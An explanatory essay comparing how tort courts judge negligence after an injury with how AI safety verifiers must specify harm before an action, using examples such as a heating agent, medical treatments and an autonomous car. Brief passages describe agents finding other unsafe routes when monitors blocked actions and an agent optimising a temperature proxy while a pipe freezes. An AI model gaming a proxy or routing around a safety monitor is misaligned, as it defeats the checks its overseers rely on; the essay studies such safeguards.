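# Judging harm after the fact and specifying it in advance: tort courts compared with automated safety verifiers

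## What a court decides after an injury and what a verifier decides before an action

Tort law is the part of private law that lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Most claims over accidents fall under negligence, the tort of careless rather than deliberate harm. A court decides such a claim ex post, after the event, when the outcome is known. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an AI system will meet a specification, a precise written condition that separates acceptable effects or actions from unacceptable ones. It works ex ante, before the system acts or its operator deploys it, when outcomes are still a matter of probability.

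One obvious condition for a verifier to check is that the system must not harm anyone. Courts have long experience of deciding whether one party's conduct harmed another, but an engineer may not be able to run their test in advance, because much of the information it uses doesn't exist until the injury happens.

Suppose an AI agent runs a block of flats, and one winter evening it proposes to switch off the heating for the night to install an update. The probability that a pipe bursts and floods a flat is 3% if the heating is off and 2% if it stays on, since pipes burst in heated buildings too. The heating goes off, a pipe bursts, and the tenant of the flooded flat wants compensation.

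### From complaint to judgment

The tenant cannot sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. She can sue the landlord who let it control the heating, or the company that made it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that existing law can already handle such cases: manufacturers are liable for defective products, users are liable for careless use, and courts and juries judge what was reasonable in the circumstances. Dickinson concedes that nobody may be able to trace a neural network's bad decision to a particular human mistake. A plaintiff who cannot prove fault then bears her own loss, unless the courts extend strict liability, which does not require proof of fault.

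A tenant suing her landlord over a flooded flat would normally do so in a state court, where the steps are much the same as in the American federal courts described here. She begins by filing a complaint, which, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for relief, such as money. The defendant can answer the complaint or move to dismiss it. One ground for dismissal that U.S. Courts lists is that the plaintiff cannot show any harm to herself from the matter in dispute. So if a tenant sued because her landlord had risked a burst pipe, but no pipe had burst, the court would normally dismiss her suit at this stage, even if the landlord had been reckless.

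If the suit survives, the judge sets a schedule for discovery, in which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other. In this case, discovery would produce the agent's logs, the temperature readings and perhaps a message in which somebody asked whether the update could wait for milder weather. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, which the judge can grant only if the parties have no real dispute about the facts that matter. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas explains that such a ruling can also decide part of a case and leave the remaining issues for trial.

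At trial, both sides present testimony, evidence and arguments. The parties may choose a judge alone or a jury, which typically consists of six to twelve randomly selected citizens, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Procedures*. The jury must ordinarily be unanimous. After its verdict, the court enters a judgment that sets the relief. For the tenant, the relief is damages, a sum meant to compensate her for her losses from the flood.

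### The elements of negligence

To win, the tenant must establish every element of negligence. Open Casebook, a platform for free law-school casebooks, lists five of them. Applied to the heating they look like this:

| Element | Question about the heating | Who usually decides | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the landlord owe the tenant care in running the heating? | Judge | A general rule that does not depend on the flood |
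| Breach | Was it careless to switch the heating off that night? | Jury | What a reasonable person could have foreseen that evening |
| Factual cause | Would the flat have stayed dry with the heating on? | Jury | What happened, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Proximate cause | Is a flood among the risks that made the decision careless? | Jury, within limits that the judge sets | The actual flood, set against the risks of that evening |
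| Damage | What did the tenant lose? | Jury | What happened |

Lawyers disagree about how many elements negligence has. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found that every American state, with perhaps two exceptions, used a four-element version. They objected to a draft of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the common law, because its basic provision listed only three elements and omitted duty. For the comparison with a verifier, the number of elements matters less than the last column of the table, which shows that negligence is not a purely backward-looking inquiry.

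Breach is the element of negligence closest to what a verifier does. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky 2009) explains that, under the Restatement, carelessness depends mainly on the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of taking precautions. The jury must therefore judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it at the time, not as it looks in hindsight. A landlord whose pipe burst need not have thought of that risk; it is enough that a reasonable landlord would have. Sometimes reasonable care also includes finding out how large a risk is. In principle, a jury should reach the same view of breach whether the pipe burst or held, but hindsight bias makes this difficult for jurors who know about the flood.

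A court can decide factual cause and damage only after an injury. Courts usually settle factual cause with the but-for test, under which conduct caused an injury if the injury would not have happened had the conduct been different. For proximate cause, the court considers both the risks that existed before the action and the harm that followed. The Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, so the court identifies the harms that the conduct risked and checks whether the actual harm is among them. Suppose a landlord switches off the heating, and a tenant who finds her flat cold goes out to a café and collides with a cyclist. She would have stayed at home unhurt if the heating had been on, but her claim would fail because the risk of such a collision is not what makes switching off the heating careless.

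The division of work between judge and jury is disputed. The Restatement starts from a strong presumption that anyone whose conduct risks physical harm owes others reasonable care, and lets a judge depart from it only for a whole class of cases and for a stated reason of principle or policy. Its drafters believed that judges were taking the question of breach away from juries by ruling that a risk was too unforeseeable to create any duty. Zipursky agrees, though he disputes much of their treatment of foreseeability. A jury's verdict on breach settles only one case and usually comes without reasons, and the next jury may judge similar facts differently. No text defines "reasonable care" in enough detail for a machine to apply, because the system relies on people to supply the detail once they have the facts.

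### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an architecture with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The paper calls a system with such a guarantee "guaranteed safe".

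An appendix puts this formally. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action, given everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because the designers may be unsure, for example, whether a risk is 3% or 4%. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system passes if the result lies in a permissible range.

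Suppose the probability of a flood tonight is 0.03 if the agent switches the heating off and 0.02 if it leaves the heating on. A limit of 0.05 allows both options, and a limit of 0.025 rules out switching the heating off. A limit of zero rules out every option, including doing nothing, so the agent cannot meet the specification "no flat may flood". One alternative, mentioned in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. If "relative to" means the difference, the limit applies to the extra percentage point rather than the full 3%.

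The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation is weaker, and an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate only as the computation goes on is weaker still. For the heating, no one could prove that no pipe will burst, so the strongest guarantee anyone could get is a bound on the probability.

Even a proof holds only within the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ about the real world. With an ε of 0.1% per night and a winter of 150 nights, that is about 86%. Yu (2026) points out in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions, so predictive accuracy alone does not show that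 a world model is safe.

People agree on what a flood is, but harm is harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that an AI system should never do anything that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. They say it could be turned into a well-defined specification given formal definitions of harm and causation, but that neither term is easy to formalise in general. They cite existing proposals and sketch one themselves, which they regard as only a starting point. They illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and in edge cases people disagree about whether someone has been harmed at all.

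A jury can decide an edge case when it arises, but whoever writes a specification has to settle it beforehand or represent the ambiguity explicitly, for instance by using several specifications at once. The specification could use a measurable proxy for harm, such as a minimum temperature at a sensor in the basement. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies may track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for them. An agent told to keep the sensor above five degrees could do so while a pipe on the top floor freezes.

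Somebody also has to choose the risk ceiling, whether 0.025 or 0.05, because no theorem determines it. Under the 2024 definition, the risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation. The public would then have a say before the event, roughly as a jury gives it one afterwards.

### One check before deployment or one before each action

The verifier may run once, before the agent takes over the building, or before each action the agent takes. A check before deployment has to cover the whole policy, through every cold spell and update while the agent is in charge, whereas a check before an action has to cover only what may follow from that action. Dalrymple and colleagues count both as guaranteed safe AI and note that shorter time horizons make verification more tractable.

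*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics of a check before each action. Several theories of the world may fit the data but disagree about how dangerous an action is. The paper compares them to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom, nobody knows which, has the correct theory. If the committee votes, that member may be outvoted. If it adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it cannot underestimate the true risk. Real theories are not equally credible, so the method weighs each by its plausibility given the data and searches for a plausible theory that predicts a high probability of harm. That prediction serves as an upper bound on the risk, and a guardrail rejects the action if the bound is too high. The bound holds only with a certain probability, and only if the true theory is among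 the candidates.

Checks on single actions can miss risk that accumulates. If the agent switches the heating off on ten separate nights, with the same independent risks each time, the chance of at least one flood rises from 18% to 26%, although each night adds at most one percentage point. Refusing the action doesn't make the building safe either, since the risk with the heating on is still 2% a night. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a more serious case, the controller of a self-driving car, which nobody can simply switch off in traffic. They want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

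### Where such guarantees stand in late 2026

No one has yet built the full architecture for an open-ended agent. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of large language model agents and found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. Fifteen of the studies check a plan before execution, eight check during execution, and six examine the record afterwards, which helps with auditing but does not prevent harm.

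Monitoring during execution is the most mature approach. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%, but its guarantees reach only one or a few steps ahead. In another study, of agents that carry out transactions for users, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correctly done in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues consider specification the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models that translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language got the meaning right in only 25% to 34% of cases. Most of the main findings rest on one or two studies in narrow domains, and the reviewers give them the lowest grade of certainty. Newer models may well translate better.

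Formal proofs, meanwhile, are becoming easier to produce. The Safeguarded AI programme, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out in 2024 to build support for the idea that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on that idea less likely than before. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning into tools that let AI agents produce formal models and proofs in bulk, and it is applying these tools to cybersecurity first. In that field, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, have held up under sustained attack by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

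According to Ammann, as proving scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to understand and audit. Proving at scale helps much more with properties that programmers can already state exactly than with a rule against harming tenants, where the hard part is writing the condition.

### The heating decision that evening and a month later

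By the following month the court can establish that the heating was off, that the pipe burst, which flat it flooded and what the repairs cost. It has the logs and a plumber's opinion on where the pipe failed and why. Each party also has a strong reason to look for errors in the other's account. The court may not have the figures of 3% and 2%. If they matter, an expert will have to testify to them, and the other side will challenge them.

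The verifier has those two figures on the evening itself, along with the inputs used to calculate them, such as the weather forecast, the age of the pipes and the indoor temperatures. The figures are only as accurate as the world model. No flood or loss has happened yet for the verifier to examine, and no opponent argues that the true risk is 6%, unless the designers have built in a component to do so.

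Out of a hundred such nights with the heating off, about three end in a flood, and only those three can give the tenant a claim for damages that a court could hear. The verifier has to rule on all hundred, and because they look alike in the evening, it must give the same answer for all of them, including the 97 or so on which the update would have gone through without trouble.

If the heating had stayed on, about two of the hundred nights would still have ended in a flood. The tenant's claim depends on whether hers was one of those. The court can't tell this from the percentages, but it might be able to tell from the plumber's report if the plumber found, for example, that the pipe froze, or that it gave way at a corroded joint that would have failed at any temperature.

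## Asking whether an action makes someone worse off, before and after it

The tenant wants to know whether her flat flooded because the heating was off. On the evening itself, the verifier could only determine whether switching the heating off made a flood more likely. Calabresi (1975), in *Concerning Cause and the Law of Torts*, distinguished these two relations. In his terms, an act is a but-for cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it, and has a causal link to the injury if it makes the injury more likely. Shavell (1980), in *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability*, called the two relations retrospective and prospective causation, because they differ in when someone judges the act.

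Switching off the heating is a prospective cause of a flood because it raises the probability of one from 2% to 3%. If a flood then happens, switching off the heating was also a retrospective cause of it only if the pipe would not have burst with the heating on.

Ben-Shahar (2000) points out in *Causation and Forseeability* that low care can raise the probability of harm only if, in some circumstances, the harm happens with low care but not with high care. So a prospective cause is always a retrospective cause in some of the ways events could unfold. But a retrospective cause need not be a prospective one, because an act that causes an injury in some circumstances may prevent one in others, leaving the overall probability of injury unchanged. A Pennsylvania court dealt with such a case in 1899.

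### A streetcar under a falling tree

A streetcar motorman was driving through the borough of Sugar Notch in a violent windstorm, well above the local limit of eight miles an hour. As he passed under a large chestnut tree, it blew down, crushed the roof of the car and injured him. He sued the borough, and a jury found it negligent for leaving the tree standing. On appeal, the borough argued that the motorman's speed was the immediate cause of his injury, because it had brought him to that spot just as the tree fell.

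In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch*, the borough argued that the motorman's speed had put him in the path of the falling tree. The argument met the but-for test, since at eight miles an hour he would have been further back. Judge Fell called it ingenious but rejected it. He wrote that it was "the merest chance" that the motorman's speed had put him there at that moment. The same thing could have happened to a slow car, and speed might just as well have carried him past the tree to safety.

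For a rough calculation, suppose the tree is equally likely to fall at any moment during the hour in which the car passes. A car 30 feet long takes about 2.6 seconds to clear a given point at eight miles an hour and about 1.3 seconds at sixteen, so speeding, if anything, lowers the chance that the car is underneath when the tree falls. The speed was a retrospective cause of the injury but not a prospective one.

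Whether an action raises the risk of an injury depends on how the injury is described. Fell acknowledged that the case might have been decided differently if the tree had fallen before the car arrived, because a fast car may be unable to stop in time. Speeding therefore raises the risk of running into a fallen tree, but not the risk that a tree falls on the roof. A specification that limits "accidents involving trees" would not distinguish between these accidents.

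Prospective causation also depends on the information in the world model. If a sensor had shown that the trunk would snap in four seconds, a speed that put the car under the tree at that moment would have been very dangerous, and a verifier with access to the sensor should have rejected it. Without the sensor, a verifier that checked only for falling trees would have approved the speeding car, and the accident would not show that it had made a mistake.

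The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Ben-Shahar cites *City of Piqua v. Morris*, an Ohio case from 1918, in which the defendant had taken too few precautions against floods. The flood was so severe that proper precautions would not have stopped it. Poor defences make flood damage more likely, so they were a prospective cause of the kind of damage that occurred, but this damage would have happened even with proper defences.

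For Ben-Shahar, *Berry* is perhaps the clearest example of the contrast. Prospective causation leads directly to the sensible result, while a court that uses only the but-for test needs another idea, such as coincidence, to reach it. Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, agrees that the speed did not change the prior chance of being hit, but he objects to Shavell's use of the case to explain strict liability, where carelessness is irrelevant. Calling the accident a coincidence requires comparing the actual speed with a more careful one, and courts do not make that comparison under strict liability.

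Courts can require both tests at once. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Calabresi (1998), by then a federal appeals judge, applied Connecticut law, which generally requires a claimant to show a but-for cause, a causal link and proximate cause. Patricia Zuchowicz was prescribed 1,600 milligrams of Danocrine a day, twice the recommended maximum. She developed a rare lung disease and died. The government admitted negligence and disputed only causation. Her husband, who continued the suit, could offer no statistics on such a dose because so few people had ever taken it.

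Calabresi treated the causal link as evidence of but-for cause. If an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a court may infer that the act caused it. The negligent party then has to bring evidence that the act did not cause the accident. Older courts had refused to draw this inference and demanded direct evidence.

On this approach, a record of the verifier's calculations could become evidence after a flood. If the agent's action sharply raised the risk of a frozen pipe, according to that record, and a pipe freezes, the landlord may have to explain why it would have frozen anyway. The verifier cannot use the court's reasoning in return, because on the evening of the action there is no injury yet to reason back from.

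### One formula for harm before and after

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) put both questions into one mathematical framework. They start from the leading philosophical account, under which an act harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it.

A structural causal model can show what would have happened under a different action. It lists the relevant variables and gives each one a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise represents everything else that matters, such as the condition of a particular pipe. Only the noise is random, so once its values are known, the model determines what happens under every action, including those nobody took.

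Let *a* be the action taken, *x* the circumstances that the action cannot affect, and *y* the outcome. *U* measures how well off the person is. The default action, *ā*, is the one with which the comparison is made, and *Y*ā is the outcome it would have led to. The harm, given that someone has observed the outcome, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over all the outcomes *y** that the default action might have had. In words, one uses what happened to update one's beliefs about the noise, reruns the model with the default action, and counts how much better off the person would have been. The "max" sets the term to zero wherever she would have been no better off, so a lucky escape in one possible case does not offset an injury in another.

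Before the action nobody knows *y*, so the formula averages over the possible outcomes:

E[h | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) · h(a, x, y).

Richens and colleagues define benefit in the same way, counting only the cases in which the person is better off than under the default. They prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Comparing expected utilities therefore gives the net effect without showing how much benefit or harm to expect.

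Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Two treatments are available, and each has a recovery rate of 80%. The response of a patient depends on three independent factors:

- Half of all patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, which then has no effect on them.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which then kills them.

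A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient on treatment 2 dies only if she is allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. With no treatment as the default and survival as all that matters, a hundred patients divide up as follows:

| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
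| Recovers only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Dies only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |

The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero, because everyone who dies on it would have died anyway. For treatment 2, it is the probability that a patient is both allergic and robust, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected benefits are 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2, so after subtracting the expected harms, both treatments are better than no treatment by 0.3.

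The formula for known outcomes gives the same figure. Suppose a patient has died after treatment 2. She must have been allergic, but the allergy does not indicate whether she was robust, so the chance that she would have lived untreated is one half, and the harm is 0.5. For a patient who recovered, the harm is zero. Since 20% of patients die, the average harm is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1.

A specification that limits only the probability of death cannot distinguish between the treatments. Richens and colleagues prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on circumstances, actions and outcomes. Under mild conditions, for every such objective, the environment can change so that an agent maximising the objective may cause needless harm, even if it retrains. They call harm needless if another action would do less expected harm without lowering expected utility.

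To compute counterfactual harm, a verifier needs a world model that describes how the outcomes of different actions are related in the same person. A model that returns only probabilities for what comes next, like those of Dalrymple and colleagues, can give the correct 80% for both treatments and the correct 50% for no treatment without determining whether the patients who die on a treatment would have lived without it.

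The harm of treatment 2 is hard to learn from data. The figure of 0.1 depends on allergy and robustness being independent. If every allergic patient were robust, the harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be zero, but the recovery rates would be the same in each case. A randomised trial that records only who recovers could not distinguish these possibilities, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

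The heating example raises the same difficulty. Let a dry flat be worth 1 and a flooded flat 0, and let the default be to leave the heating on. If every pipe that would burst with the heating on would also burst with it off, the expected harm of switching it off is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. But the running pump may sometimes burst a weak joint that would have held with the system off. Some floods would then happen only with the heating on, and the expected harm of switching it off would be higher, up to 0.03 if no flood would happen in both cases. The rise in risk is one percentage point throughout. A limit on harm "relative to doing nothing" could refer to either the rise in risk or the expected harm, and switching off the heating might meet a limit of 0.02 on one reading and exceed it on the other.

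### Whether a decision should count counterfactual harm

Should a patient who has yet to choose a treatment care about the difference between 0 and 0.1? Statisticians and computer scientists disagree.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argued in 2023 that a decision about treating a patient should take account of the probability that the treatment would save her and the probability that it would kill her. A trial measures the average effect in a group, and the same average may come from a drug that saves some people and harms nobody, or from one that saves more people and kills a few. Mueller and Pearl also showed that combining trial data with data on what people choose for themselves can narrow down the two probabilities.

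Richens and colleagues also give the example of Alice, who has invested $80 in the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can cancel the investment, scale it up or down, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An assistant that penalises variance never makes that trade. It rescales or cancels the investment, depending on the strength of the penalty, because it does not distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm strongly enough makes the trade.

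In 2023, Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn called Pearl's approach dangerously misguided. They defended ordinary decision theory, in which a doctor estimates the probability of each outcome under each treatment, given everything known about the patient, and picks the treatment with the best expected result. Because the patient will receive only one treatment, nobody will ever observe what the other would have done to her, so claims about both outcomes together rest on assumptions that data cannot test. On this view she has no reason to prefer treatment 1, since her probability of survival is 80% either way. If a test for the allergy exists, the doctor should use it, but its result changes the ordinary probabilities, so the doctor still needs no counterfactuals.

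The dispute is partly about what "harm" means. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, also in 2023, distinguished a counterfactual meaning from an interventionist one. In the interventionist sense, a treatment is harmful if patients like this one do worse on average with it than without it, which a trial can test. Treatment 2 is harmless in this sense, since 80% of patients recover instead of 50%. It is harmful in the counterfactual sense, because some patients who die with it would have lived without it. Sarvet and Stensrud stressed that the choice of definition affects which treatment a doctor should give.

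Those consequences can include more deaths. Suppose a better version of treatment 2 causes the allergy in only 15% of patients, so that 85% recover and the expected harm falls to 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting the expected harm, multiplied by a factor λ, from the expected utility. For any λ above two thirds, this rule still favours treatment 1, although five more patients in every hundred die on it than on treatment 2. Someone might accept those extra deaths because they think it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one, but they should do so knowingly.

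Tort law uses each approach at a different stage. The test for breach is close to what Dawid and Senn recommend, and only factual cause requires a counterfactual about the particular claimant. The difference also matters to whoever pays. Even if patients were indifferent between the two treatments, a hospital that had to compensate for every death it caused would expect about ten claims per hundred patients on treatment 2 and none on treatment 1.

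For a verifier, the objection about evidence seems to be the stronger one. People care about who or what caused a death and can write that preference into a specification, but the verifier then needs a causal model that supports the comparison. Where the full model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest an upper bound on the harm. With only the recovery rates to go on, that bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so it misses the difference between them that motivated the measure. Assigning zero harm to treatment 1 depends on the medical knowledge that when it fails, the disease runs its course as if untreated. Where engineers have similar knowledge about pipes, a limit on counterfactual harm may be worth the effort. Elsewhere, a limit on the increase in risk is easier to defend.

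### Choosing the baseline

Both kinds of limit compare the action with something else. In court, the claimant names the injury and the precaution the defendant failed to take, and the but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken it. Grady says that ordinary negligence cases have no cause in fact without an alleged untaken precaution.

The claimant has the advantage of choosing which precaution the defendant should have taken after the cause of the harm is known. If the plumber finds that the pipe froze, the tenant's lawyer will say that the landlord should have left the heating on. If a corroded joint gave way, the lawyer will say that the landlord should have replaced it. The judge or jury still has to decide whether omitting that precaution was careless, but nobody had to list the possible precautions in advance.

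A different baseline can reverse the answer. Grady describes a motorist who drives through a school zone at 45 miles an hour and hits a child. If the car leaves a 90-foot skid mark, a slower driver would clearly have stopped in time. If the child leaps from behind a bush directly in front of the car, a careful driver would have hit the child too, so the speeding was not a but-for cause. But neither accident would have happened if the motorist had stayed at home. Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, proposes using that baseline for negligent parties, so that a court would ask whether the harm would have happened if the driver had not been driving at all. He argues that the usual requirement is often difficult to satisfy, which weakens the law's power to discourage negligence.

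The *Zuchowicz* court likewise had to make two comparisons. The claimant had to show that the patient would have stayed healthy without Danocrine, and also that the overdose was responsible, which meant comparing what happened with what would have happened at the proper dose.

Richens and colleagues' formula takes the default action as an input, and they offer no general method for choosing it. Suppose a sick person gets no treatment. If the patient's doctor was supposed to give treatment 1, that is the default, and the expected harm of doing nothing is the probability that the patient is neither robust nor resistant, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, that is the default, and the expected harm is zero. The patient's prospects are the same in both cases, but the obligation differs, and someone has to settle it before the calculation begins.

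The default action always causes zero harm by this measure, because the formula compares it with itself. Richens and colleagues reply to critics that they do not claim the default is harmless in any deeper sense. The zero score is not a problem for an analyst who can try several defaults, but a specification with only one default exempts that action from being counted as harmful. If the designers of the heating agent made "heating off during updates" the default, the agent could switch the heating off for an update on the coldest night of the year, and the expected harm would be zero.

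"Do nothing" isn't a safe choice either, because it is ambiguous. For an agent that already runs the boiler, it could mean leaving the heating as it is or sending no more commands, after which the boiler might shut down.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms a person if it causes her utility to fall below this default. For "causes", they use Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause, which is more permissive than the but-for test.

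The paper's opening example is an autonomous car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway. The car is designed to give its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but it will hit the vehicle in eight. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries. Bob nevertheless claims that the car harmed him. He says that if it had alerted him, he could have swerved around the vehicle unhurt.

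Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other vehicle. With a default utility of 0.5 or less, the car did not harm him. With a default utility of 1, it did, provided that it could have alerted him and he would have swerved in time. The result also depends on the default action. Steering into the fence does no harm compared with doing nothing. If Bob, once alerted, would have a 10% chance of getting past unhurt and would otherwise hit the other vehicle, then steering into the fence has an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and an expected benefit of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 compared with alerting him.

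After the accident, a court can examine Bob's claim by hearing experts on reaction times and checking the car's recordings for oncoming traffic, then decide whether he would have made it. The car's verifier has to assign a number to Bob's driving before anyone knows how he would react.

In another of their examples, a hospital uses an AI system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. Both sides may agree that a human would probably have spotted the tumour. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under that policy.

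Suppose that among 1,000 patients with operable tumours, doctors would miss 100 tumours and the system would miss 60, including 20 that doctors would have found. Each missed tumour counts as one unit of harm. Against the family's baseline of human diagnosis, the system has an expected harm of 2% and an expected benefit of 6%. Against the hospital's baseline, which is the system's own policy, the expected harm is zero. A verifier that allows at most 1% expected harm would accept the system on the hospital's baseline but reject it on the family's, which would result in 40 more missed tumours.

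Beckers and colleagues accept that people may disagree about the default, and they regard this as a feature of their definition. They would treat the question of whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanasia as a disagreement about the right default. This is a convincing analysis of disputes. The family and the hospital could agree on every medical fact and on the meaning of "cause" and still reach opposite conclusions, and the definition makes clear that they disagree about the default. It can also help a court, which has to choose between the two defaults the parties have proposed.

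A verifier cannot use the definition until someone has specified the default. Without it, the specification ψ does not produce a number to compare with the ceiling. Because the default may vary with the context, the designers need a rule that assigns one to every situation the system may meet, including those they have not thought of. Beckers and colleagues describe the open default as a feature, but an engineer still has to write this part of the specification.

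One way to avoid the choice is to compare each action with the best alternative for the person concerned, whatever that turns out to be. Beckers and colleagues do something like this in a companion account of how much harm an action causes. Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 then becomes harmful, because some patients who die on it would have survived on treatment 2. The probability of this in their model is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. The probability of harm is also 0.16 for treatment 2, and it is 0.46 for no treatment. With a ceiling of 10%, the verifier would forbid all three options, although a doctor who cannot tell the patients apart has no better one.

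Another way is to require an action to pass under several defaults at once, much as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications where a term is ambiguous. This would stop the hospital from choosing the comparison that suits it. But the outcome then depends on the strictest default, and for the brain scans that means 40 more missed tumours.

The remaining option is to choose a default for each type of case and defend it in public before the system runs. For the heating, the default might be what a careful caretaker would do on such a night. This seems close to what a court would use, and it prevents an update from counting as harmless by definition. The designers would then have to specify what a careful caretaker does in terms a machine can check.

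## Several sufficient causes and causes that were overtaken

Even when everyone agrees on the baseline, the but-for test can fail if something else would have caused the same injury anyway. *Premises Liability* (2024), a model jury instruction from Massachusetts, gives the example of two campers who each carelessly leave a campfire burning in a dry forest. The fires escape, merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire alone would have destroyed. If either camper had put out his fire, the other fire would still have burnt the lodge down, so neither camper is a but-for cause of the loss, even though their fires destroyed the lodge.

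Lawyers call it overdetermination when two or more causes were each enough to produce the injury. In preemption, one cause produces the injury before another that would also have produced it takes effect. If the first fire burns the lodge down an hour before the second arrives, again neither camper is a but-for cause, but this time only the first camper's fire burnt the lodge.

### Two fires in court

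Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* corrects the but-for test for overdetermined harm. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time in the absence of the others, each counts as a factual cause. Massachusetts jurors hear the example of the campfires and then learn that they can skip the usual but-for finding. They need only find that the defendant's negligence would have been necessary for the harm if the other cause had been absent.

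The instruction follows the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Doull v. Foster* (2021). Earlier Restatements treated each of the two fires as a "substantial factor" in the harm. The court dropped that phrase as confusing, partly because it seems odd to call something a substantial factor when it may not have been a cause at all. The case did not involve overdetermination. A patient had died of a lung disease after a nurse practitioner negligently failed to diagnose her blood clots, and the jury found that the negligence had not caused her death. Her family wanted the looser substantial-factor test because there were several possible causes. The court held that the but-for test can usually separate the causes that mattered from those that did not. It recognised that the test fails when several causes are each sufficient, and in some cases involving asbestos and other toxic substances,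 where nobody may be able to prove which exposures were necessary for the harm.

Liability may depend on who or what started the other fire. In *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co.*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, a railway's fire had merged with a fire of unknown origin. The court treated the two fires as equal and said that the railway would be liable for all the damage even if a third person had started the other fire. It stressed that nothing in the record suggested a natural origin.

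Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, explains that under section 27 a negligent fire is a cause even if the other fire was innocent, but that the section leaves open how much the negligent party must pay. A 2022 draft of the Restatement's rules on remedies tried to fill the gap:

| When the other cause strikes | The other cause is also a tort | The other cause is natural |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time | Both wrongdoers may have to pay | The draft takes no position |
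| Later, but before trial | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole loss | The first wrongdoer pays only for losses up to that point |

Sebok finds the bottom row hard to defend. Suppose a basketball player earns $1 million a year on a five-year contract, and a careless cyclist ends his career. A year later, on the day before the trial, a doctor's malpractice paralyses both the player's legs. Under the draft, the cyclist owes $5 million. If a disease had paralysed the player instead, the cyclist would owe $1 million. Sebok does not see why a natural event should relieve the first wrongdoer when a second wrong does not. In both cases, the court takes account of an event a year after the injury, which no check before the accident could have included.

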